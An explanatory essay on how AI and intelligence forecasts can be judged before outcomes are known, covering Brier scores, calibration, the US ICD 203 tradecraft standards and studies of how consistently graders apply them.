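# Judging AI forecasts and judgments before the truth is known

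## Why some estimates cannot be checked, and what accuracy would mean

AI systems now estimate probabilities for a wide range of questions, and people often have to act on those estimates long before anyone can tell how good they were. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system how likely it is that a vaccine against hepatitis C will exist within ten years, and the system answers 15%. The ministry has to set its budget for antiviral treatment this month, and the right budget at 15% differs a good deal from the right budget at 50%. Nobody can check the estimate by then, but officials can examine the system's argument for it, compare it with other forecasts, or look up how the system did on earlier questions. How much these checks reveal about accuracy is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from intelligence analysis, forecasting tournaments and the testing of AI systems.

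AI systems are routinely asked for forecasts that cannot be checked for years. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores AI systems and people on questions about the future. Many of its questions require eight forecasts, at horizons from seven days to ten years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reprints a template for questions about whether a vaccine for a named disease will exist by a given date. On the benchmark questions that have come due, AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the benchmark dates from 2024, so its first ten-year forecasts cannot be checked until 2034.

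### Three ways an estimate escapes checking

The vaccine question has a clear answer that comes too late. Forecasters say that a question resolves when it gets its answer and is unresolved until then. Even the usual wait of a week or more slows work on forecasting methods, so *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark whose questions resolve in two or three days. The problem is greater for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has a track record of forecasting its arrival, since it has not arrived. Governments may have to make their largest decisions about it before it does.

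Intelligence services faced this problem decades ago. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions reviewed in 1951. The reviewers counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". A March 1950 assessment of the likelihood of war with the Soviet Union set no end date, so it could have stayed open for the rest of the Cold War.

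Other estimates can never be checked. If the ministry turns down a proposal to pay for a large vaccine trial, it may still want to know how much the trial would have raised the chance of a vaccine, but no one can observe what would have happened if it had paid. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) note in *Reciprocal Scoring* that most questions about the effects of policies, the ones policymakers most need answered, have this problem. Asking for two ordinary forecasts, such as deaths from COVID-19 if the government mandates masks and deaths if it does not, doesn't solve it. Only one of the two can be checked, and the difference between them is a poor estimate of the mandate's effect. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with the mandate.

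Warnings can also be impossible to check when people act on them. Riehle gives the example of an intelligence unit that warns of an attack, after which the army mobilises and the attack never comes. Either the unit was wrong or the mobilisation deterred the enemy, and we can't tell which without knowing what would have happened if the unit had given no warning.

Some judgments also have no agreed test. The ministry might ask how strongly an encouraging early trial supports the view that a candidate vaccine works. Even if the vaccine later succeeds, people can disagree about whether the evidence was strong at the time, because weak evidence sometimes points to the right conclusion. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) also places in this class judgments of how insightful an explanation is and how much the answer to a question would tell us. The 15% itself rests on a series of such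 judgments about which trials matter and how much.

Loose wording can make an ordinary forecast impossible to check. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) examines a 2007 US intelligence estimate that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Five readers agreed fairly well on the probability those words implied, putting it between 70% and 85%. But when two experts later tried to judge whether the forecast had come true, one called it definitely false and the other could not answer.

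### What makes a probability accurate

The usual measure for questions that do resolve is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If no hepatitis C vaccine appears, the forecast of 15% scores 0.15² = 0.0225, and if one does appear it scores 0.85² = 0.7225. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Scores from two publications may not be comparable because conventions differ. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes that real tournaments use twice the squared error, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reverses the sign so that higher is better.

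Forecasters can expect their best Brier score when they state the probability they believe. If an event has probability p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't control. The second is smallest when q equals p.

Good accuracy on average requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Lehner and colleagues found 15 events that intelligence products had described in words implying about a 60% chance. Seven of them happened, compared with the nine that perfect calibration would have required. At 80% the match was much closer, with 28 of 34 events occurring. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. *On Individual Risk*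 (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of a place where it rains every other day to show why calibration is not enough. A forecaster who says 50% each evening is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, who has a crystal ball, is also perfectly calibrated but says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one.

The Brier score tells these two apart, giving the first 0.25 and the second 0. MacKay sets out the arithmetic. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Then, with lower scores better,

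average Brier score = f(1 − f) + calibration error − discrimination,

where f is the share of all the events that happened. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the frequency observed in it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency in a group and f, so it is zero for anyone who lumps all events together.

None of this gives a meaning to "15% was right" for one vaccine. The vaccine will exist in ten years or it will not, and neither result makes 15% correct. Dawid drops the idea of a true individual probability and judges forecasts against outcomes over suitable groups of cases. Whether a probability is valid then depends on the information behind it. A forecaster who knows only how often vaccine programmes succeed might say 15% where one who has seen the trial data says 40%, and both could be well calibrated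 over many cases. Dawid also proves that if two forecasters share the same information and pass every calibration test it allows, their forecasts must converge in the long run. The theorem still does not fix the probability for any single case, since either forecaster could change a finite number of forecasts and still pass in the limit.

### How little a single outcome tells

The ministry would still have difficulty judging the forecast in ten years, because one outcome is very weak evidence about its quality.

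Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%. Dawid would object to the term "true chance", but assuming one makes the arithmetic possible. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%, the formula above gives them expected Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.13. The first forecaster does better by 0.08 in the nine cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen, but worse by 0.32 when it does. The difference per question therefore has a mean of 0.04 in favour of the first forecaster and a standard deviation of 0.12, three times the mean.

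Averaging over n questions divides the noise by √n. For the mean difference to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error, 0.12/√n, has to fall to 0.02, which takes 36 questions. The worse forecaster then has only about a 2% chance of being ahead, but an observer who insists on seeing a gap of two standard errors before drawing a conclusion will see one only about half the time. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Thirty-six forecasts about a single pandemic share so many causes that they provide much less information than 36 independent forecasts.

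This example is also generous, because forecasters 20 points apart are easy to separate. For events near 50%, MacKay compares a forecaster who is off by ten points with one who knows the true chances. The worse forecaster still scores better 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. Gaps between leading forecasters can be even smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which predates the finding of parity, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017. If the difference per question had the same spread as in the example above, it would take about 200 independent questions to establish a gap that small.

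Identifying the best forecaster in a large field is harder still. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score, while some of the many middling forecasters make errors that happen to improve their scores. The simulation treats contestants' errors as independent, which Aldous admits is unrealistic, since real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err together. The result is still a reason for caution about the top AI model on a long leaderboard. MacKay, who won a departmental tournament on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, thinks the win was probably luck.

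### Grades that need no outcome

The Brier score is an outcome score, which grades a judgment by what happened. A process score grades how someone reached or argued a judgment, without knowledge of the outcome. The best-documented example is the tradecraft standards of the US intelligence agencies, which cover, among other things, whether a report explains its uncertainties. A process score is available on the day the ministry must decide and, unlike calibration, can be applied to a single estimate. Many analysts prefer process scores on principle. As Lehner and colleagues paraphrase their argument, excellent analysis can produce a wrong forecast and poor analysis a right one, so reviewers should look at the reasoning.

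They reply that people who review their own profession's reasoning often learn the wrong lessons. They cite a study in which doctors who said they were 80% certain a patient had pneumonia were right about 18% of the time. They consider a critical review the proper response to one surprising failure, but think its lessons remain hypotheses until someone tests them against outcomes across many cases.

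A process score needs evidence of both reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how consistently different graders give the same work the same score. (Statisticians also use the word for the calibration term in the Brier score, which is unrelated.) Predictive validity is how well the process score correlates with later accuracy. Reliability is much easier to achieve. Any two people will agree on the number of words in a report, for example, but that number may be unrelated to whether the report's forecasts come true. Both requirements also apply in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, often with AI help.

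Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, r, and correlations are hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offers a more natural reading. Pick two items at random and ask how often the one with the higher process score is also the more accurate. The answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates it with Karl Pearson's old data on height, where fathers and sons correlate at .40: if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

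| Correlation r | Chance that the higher-scored item is the more accurate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .07 | 52% |
| .19 | 56% |
| .40 | 63% |
| .51 | 67% |
| .80 | 80% |

The formula assumes that the two measures are jointly normal, meaning that each measure, and any weighted sum of the two, follows a bell curve. It gives the chance of agreement implied by Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings agree. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) notes that the expression for tau also holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions. Averages over many questions are reasonably close to jointly normal, but Brier scores on single yes-or-no questions are not, because they cluster at a few values.

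Suppose a grader can always tell the 10% forecaster from the 30% forecaster in the earlier example. Across single forecasts, half from each forecaster, the grades would correlate with accuracy at only about .10, because the outcomes depend mostly on chance. The formula would convert that correlation to 53%, although the better forecaster gets the better score nine times in ten. If each accuracy score were an average over 36 independent questions, the same grader's correlation would rise to about .53. A correlation at the forecast level, which uses the accuracy of single forecasts, is therefore not comparable with one at the forecaster level, which uses a person's or a model's average accuracy over many forecasts.

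## How intelligence agencies grade analysis against process standards

US intelligence agencies have graded the quality of their own reports since at least the 1980s, when the CIA set up a Product Evaluation Staff, as Riehle recounts. Grading became a legal duty for all of the agencies after they failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Official inquiries examined the analysis in both cases, and Congress responded with rules on how analysts should work.

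The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It also required the director to appoint someone to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and in line with "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft" (the profession's word for its working methods is "tradecraft"). That person may not help produce any particular report, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*.

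The act contained four tradecraft standards. ODNI raised the number to eight in 2007, when it issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and later to nine (Bishop, 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). The version signed in January 2015 still applies, with technical amendments. One amendment gave more independence to the ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Another requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year.

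### The nine standards

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text of ICD 203, reports must meet the act's general requirements and nine tradecraft standards. Officials call each of the nine by a one-word name.

| Standard | What a report must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe how good they are |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely events are and how confident the analyst is, and explain why |
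| 3. Distinguishing | Keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| 5. Relevance | Address matters its readers have to deal with, and the implications for them |
| 6. Logic | Put the main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning |
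| 7. Consistency | Say whether its judgments differ from those in earlier reports, and why |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and word them clearly |
| 9. Visual | Use charts, maps or pictures where they work better than text |

ICD 203 assigns probability ranges to the words analysts use for likelihood. For example, "very unlikely" or "highly improbable" means a 5% to 20% chance, and "likely" or "probable" means 55% to 80%. Analysts also may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rules. But an analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework for probabilities, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome.

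Standard 8 requires analysts to make correct forecasts without avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also state the likelihood, timing and nature of an expected event precisely enough that someone could check the forecast later.

### How a review works

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group reviews a random sample of the agencies' reports each year. Its graders follow the Rating Scale, a 26-page guide that ODNI has not published. The fullest public description is a blog post by Tim van Gelder of SWARM, a research team that studied the scale. For each standard, the guide gives a definition, brief instructions for choosing a grade and about a page of further advice. Graders rate every standard except accuracy as 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent).

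Two graders read a report separately, grade it on each standard and explain their grades in written comments. They then discuss any differences and agree on a single set of grades. A third grader, who took no part in that discussion, reviews the agreed grades. Graders are supposed to allow for a report's length, purpose, classification and deadline, so a one-page warning written overnight need not discuss alternatives as fully as a long estimate.

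The grades go into a database, and staff use the totals to show where analysts need more training. ODNI also publishes examples of outstanding reports every year. According to Bishop, it has handed out tens of thousands of laminated lanyard cards that list the standards for analysts.

Each agency also runs its own reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, has had a Product Evaluation Board since about 2008. Every six months the board draws a random sample of reports and gives each one to two analysts from a different division than the author's. These analysts have probably not seen the report and may know little about its subject. Like ODNI's graders, they score it separately on a scale of 0 to 3, then meet to agree on the grades and explain each one in writing. The DIA encourages every analyst to serve as a grader at least once. It reports the scores only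 in aggregate, because their purpose is to improve training and management, and no analyst receives a personal grade.

In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then the DIA's deputy director for analysis, said that the board's grades and ODNI's showed steady improvement. Grades might have risen because the analysis got better or because analysts learned what graders look for. Riehle quotes a more basic objection from Josh Kerbel, who fears that the standards have become "the be-all, end-all" of quality and discourage the creative thinking that complex problems need. Bishop answers that even many critics think the standards are better than what came before. The standards raise the minimum quality of reports, if not the maximum.

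The 2004 act required an annual report to Congress on the findings of ODNI's reviews, and in 2019 an annual briefing replaced the report. Congress dropped the briefing from the law in December 2025, although ICD 203 still directs ODNI to prepare findings for Congress. The law now requires a yearly list of the reports that drew complaints, and each agency must explain how it weighs compliance with the standards in bonuses and promotions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's text of the December law (2025) also provides for a yearly survey of the agencies' staff on objectivity.

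The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate's calendar in May, would write all nine standards into law. Most reports of 300 words or more would need a section explaining how they handled sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes from earlier judgments. Agencies would also have to develop measures of compliance and use them to evaluate individual analysts, a practice the DIA's board has deliberately avoided.

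Officials can also cite the standards when they withdraw a report. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. According to the agency's press release, quoted by the conservative outlet RedState (2026), he did so because the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked out the reports, so they were not a random sample, and the order doesn't show how they would have fared in an ordinary review.

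### Accuracy and influence

Riehle, a US counterintelligence analyst for over 30 years, describes three tests that agencies have applied to a report: whether it complied with standards, whether its forecasts came true, and whether it influenced a decision.

ODNI's graders normally leave standard 8 out of their reviews because so many forecasts are unresolved or too vague to check. The Rating Scale has no numerical grades for this standard. Its levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how an analyst worded a judgment, not whether it was right.

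The British review of 1951 shows what grading in hindsight can add. All three assessments that the reviewers judged incorrect concerned China. The reviewers blamed the errors on a lack of intercepted communications and a poor understanding of the Chinese leaders, a weakness that a grader checking for clear argument could easily have missed. But they also saw that their count left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's worst failures. The committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950, so there were no forecasts of these events to count. The reviewers also admitted that equivocal drafting had given the committee "a fairly wide margin of error".

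The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's most authoritative forecasts, tried something similar from 1955. It usually waited six to twelve months and then sorted its judgments into "on target", "off the mark" and "cannot tell". Officials hoped to calculate the share of judgments that were right. Abbot Smith, who later directed the office, wrote in 1969 that he had tried to do this and "it proved to be impossible".

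More recent attempts to measure accuracy have produced figures, but unclear wording still makes some judgments hard to score. In a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts, two outside experts found about 80% clear enough to judge. ODNI has assessed accuracy at an agency's request, including for the Office of Naval Intelligence in a report released in 2016. About 87% of judgments about the future from the intelligence agencies as a whole "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the naval office, but 45% of all the judgments were "unclear". The percentages also don't account for difficulty, so an office could easily reach 87% by making only safe forecasts.

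Influence is harder still to measure. Riehle once sent a report to an official and a few days later saw an operation that closely matched it, but never learned whether the report had influenced it. Agencies attach feedback forms to their reports, but few readers fill them in. In a 2015 survey of government readers, only 15% said they had seen a report from the Office of Naval Intelligence. Some practitioners nevertheless think usefulness should come first. An article in The Cipher Brief criticizes ICD 203 for listing relevance fifth among nine standards, on the sixth of eight pages.

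A report can be accurate and meet most process standards but still have little influence. In October 1990 a US estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break apart within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most of the present standards, but it had little effect on policy. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two who considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia did not accept its conclusions. An overseer deciding whether to trust an estimate can ignore its influence, because officials' response to an estimate doesn't change how much trust it deserves.

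### Grading an AI forecast memo

Suppose the AI system in the vaccine example supports its 15% with the following memo. All the facts in it are invented.

> A licensed hepatitis C vaccine is very unlikely within ten years (15%). Of 40 vaccine programmes that reached the same stage, six led to a licensed vaccine within ten years. Confidence in this estimate is low, because few of those programmes targeted a virus that mutates so fast. Reports indicate that the leading candidate did well in an early trial, and its developer will have the money for a large one. The estimate should rise to about 40% if the large trial shows that the vaccine prevents lasting infection, and fall to about 5% if the trial fails. A vaccine from another developer is also possible.

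The Rating Scale is not public, so the grades below are based on the wording of ICD 203. Another grader might give a grade one point higher or lower.

The memo earns a 3 on uncertainty. It uses the right term for 15%, "very unlikely", and gives its confidence level in a separate sentence, with a reason. It also names the trial result that would change the estimate and says by how much. A memo that said only "a vaccine could emerge within ten years, although considerable uncertainty remains" would earn a 1, because it doesn't say how much uncertainty there is or where it comes from. The 3 doesn't mean that the 15% estimate is right. If the virus mutates unusually fast, the chance of success should probably be lower than six in 40, and the memo doesn't allow for that. This is a fault of reasoning, which belongs under standard 6.

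The memo earns a 1 on sourcing. The ministry can learn from "reports indicate" that some evidence exists, but not who produced it or how good it is. To earn a 3, the memo would have to identify the trial, give its date and number of participants, and disclose that the developer ran it and has an interest in a favourable result. It would also have to identify who compiled the list of 40 programmes, since the whole estimate depends on that list.

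The memo also scores 1 on distinguishing evidence from assumptions. It presents 15% as an estimate, but it states that the developer "will have the money" as though this were known. A version that scores 3 might read: "We assume that the developer can pay for a large trial. If it cannot, the estimate falls to about 5%. A funding announcement in the next year would support the assumption."

The memo also gets a 1 for alternatives, because it mentions another developer but does not assess its chances. It could get a 3 by attributing about three of the 15 percentage points to a rival vaccine, explaining what would have to go right for that vaccine, and adding that its chances would look better if human trials began within two years.

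That makes 6 points out of 12. The memo would get 12 with the better sentences, and its estimate could still be 15%. Both versions would then get the same Brier score, whatever happened. The longer version would still be more useful to the ministry, because officials could call the developer about its funding or ask a vaccine specialist about the list of 40.

The Rating Scale neither requires nor forbids adding up the grades. Van Gelder points out that a simple sum gives charts the same weight as logic, so a report full of reasoning blunders could make up for them with high grades on other standards. Multiplying the grades would prevent this, but a report with a 0 for visuals would get 0 overall. Another option is a rule, such as rating a report excellent only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good. Someone would still have to decide which standards matter most, and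 that probably varies between reports.

Careful grading is also a lot of work. To judge whether the memo has covered the plausible alternatives, a grader has to think of them independently and estimate their chances. Van Gelder suspects that this can be as difficult as writing the report, and a tired grader may just check that a sentence about alternatives exists. He suggests a method that takes less work. A report starts with full marks and loses points for each problem the grader finds, and an expert can often spot the serious ones quickly. But this gives authors less complete feedback, and it would not help a ministry official who knows too little about vaccines to notice what is wrong.

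### Attempts to improve or automate review

ODNI grades reports after publication, too late to improve them. Bishop describes how text editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, tried to use the standards earlier. They turned ODNI's grading guide into a checklist and labelled each of their changes with the standard it served. At first they only wanted to measure how much editing contributed to quality. They came to think that analysts who saw the standard behind each change might accept it more readily and follow the standards more closely. Bishop presents this as a promising practice but gives no measurements of its effect.

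The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, ran a programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) that paid university teams to develop online tools for groups to reason through problems together. One of them, Van Gelder's SWARM team, used the Rating Scale in its research exercises and gave participants an overall score that combined the grades. Van Gelder knew of no published research on the scale's reliability or validity from before 2017, when SWARM began to study whether graders agree.

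IARPA's REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) uses AI to help analysts while they work. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, dates its launch to 2023 and says the software points analysts to relevant evidence they have not considered, including evidence against their view. According to the memo, it also checks their logic by comparing competing explanations, showing where the evidence for each is strong or weak, and pointing out gaps in the argument. These functions overlap with the standards on alternatives and logic, and if they work well they could spare human graders some of the hardest thinking. Bokhari reports no results on whether analysts who use REASON write better reports or make more accurate forecasts. He would prefer AI to draft much of the analysis, while people concentrate on forecasting and check the drafts for invented facts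 and other errors before publication.

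## Whether graders agree, and what the rating scale measures

If one grader gives the vaccine memo 6 points out of 12 and another gives it 10, the score depends heavily on the grader and tells the ministry little about the memo. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, reported the first published experiments on how often this happens. They argue that ICD 203 can improve analysis only if three assumptions hold: different people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments test consistency and reasoning but not accuracy. Manger and van der Weide (2025) have since studied accuracy in the Dutch armed forces, in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*.

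### How to measure agreement

The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Grades vary partly because some reports are better than others and partly because graders disagree about the same report. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the reports:

ICC = variance between reports / (variance between reports + variance from disagreement).

If differences between reports contribute a variance of 4 and disagreement between graders contributes 6, the ICC for a single grader is 4/10, or .40. It would be 1 if graders always agreed and 0 if their grades were unrelated to the report they were reading. If one grader always gives two points less than the other, an ordinary correlation between them stays at 1, but the ICC falls. The ICC also falls when the reports are all about equally good, because there is little real difference for graders to find. An ICC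 from one set of reports may therefore not hold for another.

Averaging several graders helps. If three people grade each report independently, the variance from disagreement drops from 6 to 2, and the reliability of their average is 4/6, or .67. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer without the variances. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

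With r = .40 and k = 3, that is 1.2/1.8 = .67. Ten graders would reach .87.

By convention, an ICC below .40 is poor, .40 to .59 is fair, .60 to .74 is good and anything higher is excellent. These labels are fairly generous. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) uses them for experts who grade the safety of AI systems, but it also reports a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and treats values below .67 as too unreliable to support conclusions. The ICC also has several versions, and *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, describes the choice between them as complicated. Small differences between studies therefore deserve little attention.

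### Two experiments with students

Marcoci and colleagues recruited 41 postgraduate students in London who knew how university grading rubrics work but had never seen the Rating Scale. The students had about half an hour to read the scale. They graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students grading each report. Each problem included all the information needed to solve it, so graders needed no knowledge of real countries or weapons. The researchers left out the standard on consistency with earlier reports because there were none.

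The student graders agreed poorly. The average of three students' total scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .294, which implies an ICC of about .12 for one student by the Spearman-Brown formula.

In the second experiment, 36 other students first practised in groups of two or three, spending 45 minutes reading a problem and a report and agreeing on the report's grades. Each student then worked alone to grade one of 13 reports from the first experiment. For the ten reports that had three graders, the ICC of the three graders' average rose to .612, or about .34 for a single student. The typical gap between two students' total scores fell from 5.4 points to 4.1, out of 24.

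The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. With only ten reports, the 95% confidence interval for the .612 runs from −.10 to .89. The design may also have exaggerated the benefit of practice, because students who had practised together then graded the same report. If one group had learned to read the scale harshly, all its members would have given their report a lower score, and this would have raised the ICC as if the report were really worse than the others. Some improvement was also likely without practice, because the researchers had picked the 13 reports on which graders had agreed least the first time. The effect of this selection was probably small, since the typical gap on those reports had been 5.6 points, hardly more than for the full set.

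Practice helped most with the standards on uncertainty, alternatives, relevance and visuals. Students still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the logic of the argument and the accuracy standard, which covers how clearly a report's judgments are worded. A ministry official would most want a dependable grade on sources and logic.

Agreement also depended on how the grades were combined. Marcoci and colleagues compared a simple sum with a stricter rule, under which a report had to reach a minimum on every standard to earn a given overall level. Under such a rule, one disputed grade can change the overall result. The ICC for three graders under the stricter rule was about zero without practice. With practice, it was .491, compared with .612 for the simple sum.

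### Why three graders

The SWARM team then ran a larger study with a better design. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays each graded the same 64 reports over four working days. They first trained for two hours, grading practice reports and arguing over the differences until they agreed on how to read the scale. After that, they could not discuss the reports with each other.

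| Graders averaged | ICC found | Spearman-Brown prediction from one grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .37 | – |
| 2 | .50 | .54 |
| 3 | .61 | .63 |
| 6 | .77 | .78 |
| 15 | .90 | .90 |

The formula predicts the results well. The longer training seems to have added little, since a single grader was about as reliable as the second student experiment implied.

The team recommends at least three graders, the smallest number whose average reached the "good" band. They consider this a minimum because real intelligence problems are harder and messier than invented ones. Dropping the standard on visuals, on which graders agreed very little, also raised the figure. Without that standard, three graders reached .76, almost as good as six graders using every standard.

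ODNI's reviews also involve three people, as van Gelder points out, but the first two settle their differences by discussion instead of averaging. Nobody has published a test of whether discussion works better than averaging. In a discussion, a grader can point out a flaw that a colleague missed, but a confident grader can also talk a colleague out of a correct objection. ODNI's graders have more training and experience than the people in these studies, which should help them agree.

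### What more graders can and cannot fix

Unreliable grades limit how strongly any process score can correlate with accuracy. If the errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the accuracy scores).

Suppose the quality that graders are trying to judge correlates with accuracy at .50, and the accuracy scores are perfectly reliable. One person's grades, with a reliability of .37, would then correlate with accuracy at only about .30. Averaging the grades of three people would raise the correlation to .39, and averaging those of fifteen would raise it to .47. Even if quality and accuracy were perfectly correlated, one person's grades could not correlate with accuracy above about .60.

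Accuracy scores are also noisy. Ratings from the grader who could always tell the 10% forecaster from the 30% forecaster correlated only .10 with the accuracy of single forecasts. With a reliability of .37, that correlation would shrink to .06. So when a study finds almost no correlation, it may be because good reasoning doesn't help, or just because the study used too few graders and outcomes.

Adding graders removes only the errors that cancel out when their grades are averaged. Three officials who know nothing about viruses might all give the vaccine memo's logic a 3, although the memo doesn't account for mutation. Thirty more officials like them would give the same wrong grade. The ICC can't distinguish this kind of shared error from a real quality of the report. Copies of a single language model used as graders could likewise all miss the same flaw.

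### Whether the scale captures good reasoning

Checking the grades for shared mistakes requires an independent measure of good reasoning. Marcoci and colleagues used ratings by members of the SWARM team, who had scored the same reports from 0 to 100 without the Rating Scale. The students' grades correlated with these ratings at .293 without practice and .614 with it. By Dunlap's formula, the students and the SWARM members would agree on which of two reports was better about 59% of the time without practice and 71% with it.

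This is moderate evidence that the scale captures something experts care about. But the second correlation comes from only 13 reports, and the experts were an imperfect standard of comparison. They were test users of SWARM's software, the same group that had written the reports, and they knew the problems well. Van Gelder says the team merely assumed they were experts for the study, because there is no gold standard for the quality of intelligence reports.

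His own criticisms start with the wording of the standards, some of which cover several things at once. The sourcing standard, for example, covers sources, data and methods, so it is unclear how to grade a report that describes its sources meticulously but omits its methods. Other standards overlap. Much intelligence analysis consists of finding the best explanation for some evidence, and doing this well requires comparing alternatives, so a report that neglects them may lose points under both the alternatives and logic standards.

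Van Gelder also thinks the guidance suits neither beginners nor experts. Whole textbooks cover how to assess an argument, and they don't always agree, so two pages on logic cannot tell a beginner which of four grades to give. Experts have little need for so much instruction.

The more serious problem is box-ticking, in which graders reward the signs of good analysis instead of the analysis itself. Several of the 15 graders in the SWARM study complained about this afterwards. One felt that the scale gave too much credit for headings that separated evidence from assumptions, even when the author had separated them badly. Another had given a report a very high score because its message was clear and well argued, even though it didn't answer the question. A third noticed that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, but would lose points if its author tried to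 explain the probability and made a mistake. An analyst who learned this would have a reason to explain less.

The Melbourne researchers have since turned the idea of deducting points for flaws into a method called the Reasoning Stress Test. Graders look for particular kinds of reasoning flaws and judge whether the arguments establish the conclusion. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, an appeal for volunteers, describes a plan to assign people at random to this method or the Rating Scale and see which better helps them tell well-reasoned reports from poorly reasoned ones.

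### Rigour, creativity and minimum standards

Thorburn, van Gelder and colleagues went further in 2023, concluding, as Riehle reports, that grades on the Rating Scale are not a valid measure of analytic rigour and that no good measure exists yet. One of the six authors, Barry Zulauf, is a former ODNI ombuds. The group defines rigorous work as logical (free of fallacies), objective (free from the influence of the analyst's wishes and interests), thorough (complete and attentive to detail), stringent (following the relevant rules) and acute (picking up on issues and subtleties that matter).

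By this definition, compliance with ICD 203 is mainly a matter of stringency. The improved vaccine memo, with its sources named and its assumptions labelled, would be stringent and fairly thorough, but not acute, because its author didn't ask whether a fast-mutating virus belongs in the same group as the other 40. The definition explains what the grades miss, but it doesn't make grading easier. A grader can check whether a memo names its sources just by reading it, but needs to know something about vaccines to notice that it overlooks mutation.

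The conclusion also depends on accepting this definition of rigour, and practitioners disagree about what rigour means. Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, a collection of statements gathered by a University of Melbourne laboratory, includes one that ICD 203 formalises the requirements for rigour and another that it is "simplistic and counterproductive". Several contributors describe standards as a minimum and rigour as something more ambitious. One warns that thoughtless box-ticking can make analysis less rigorous.

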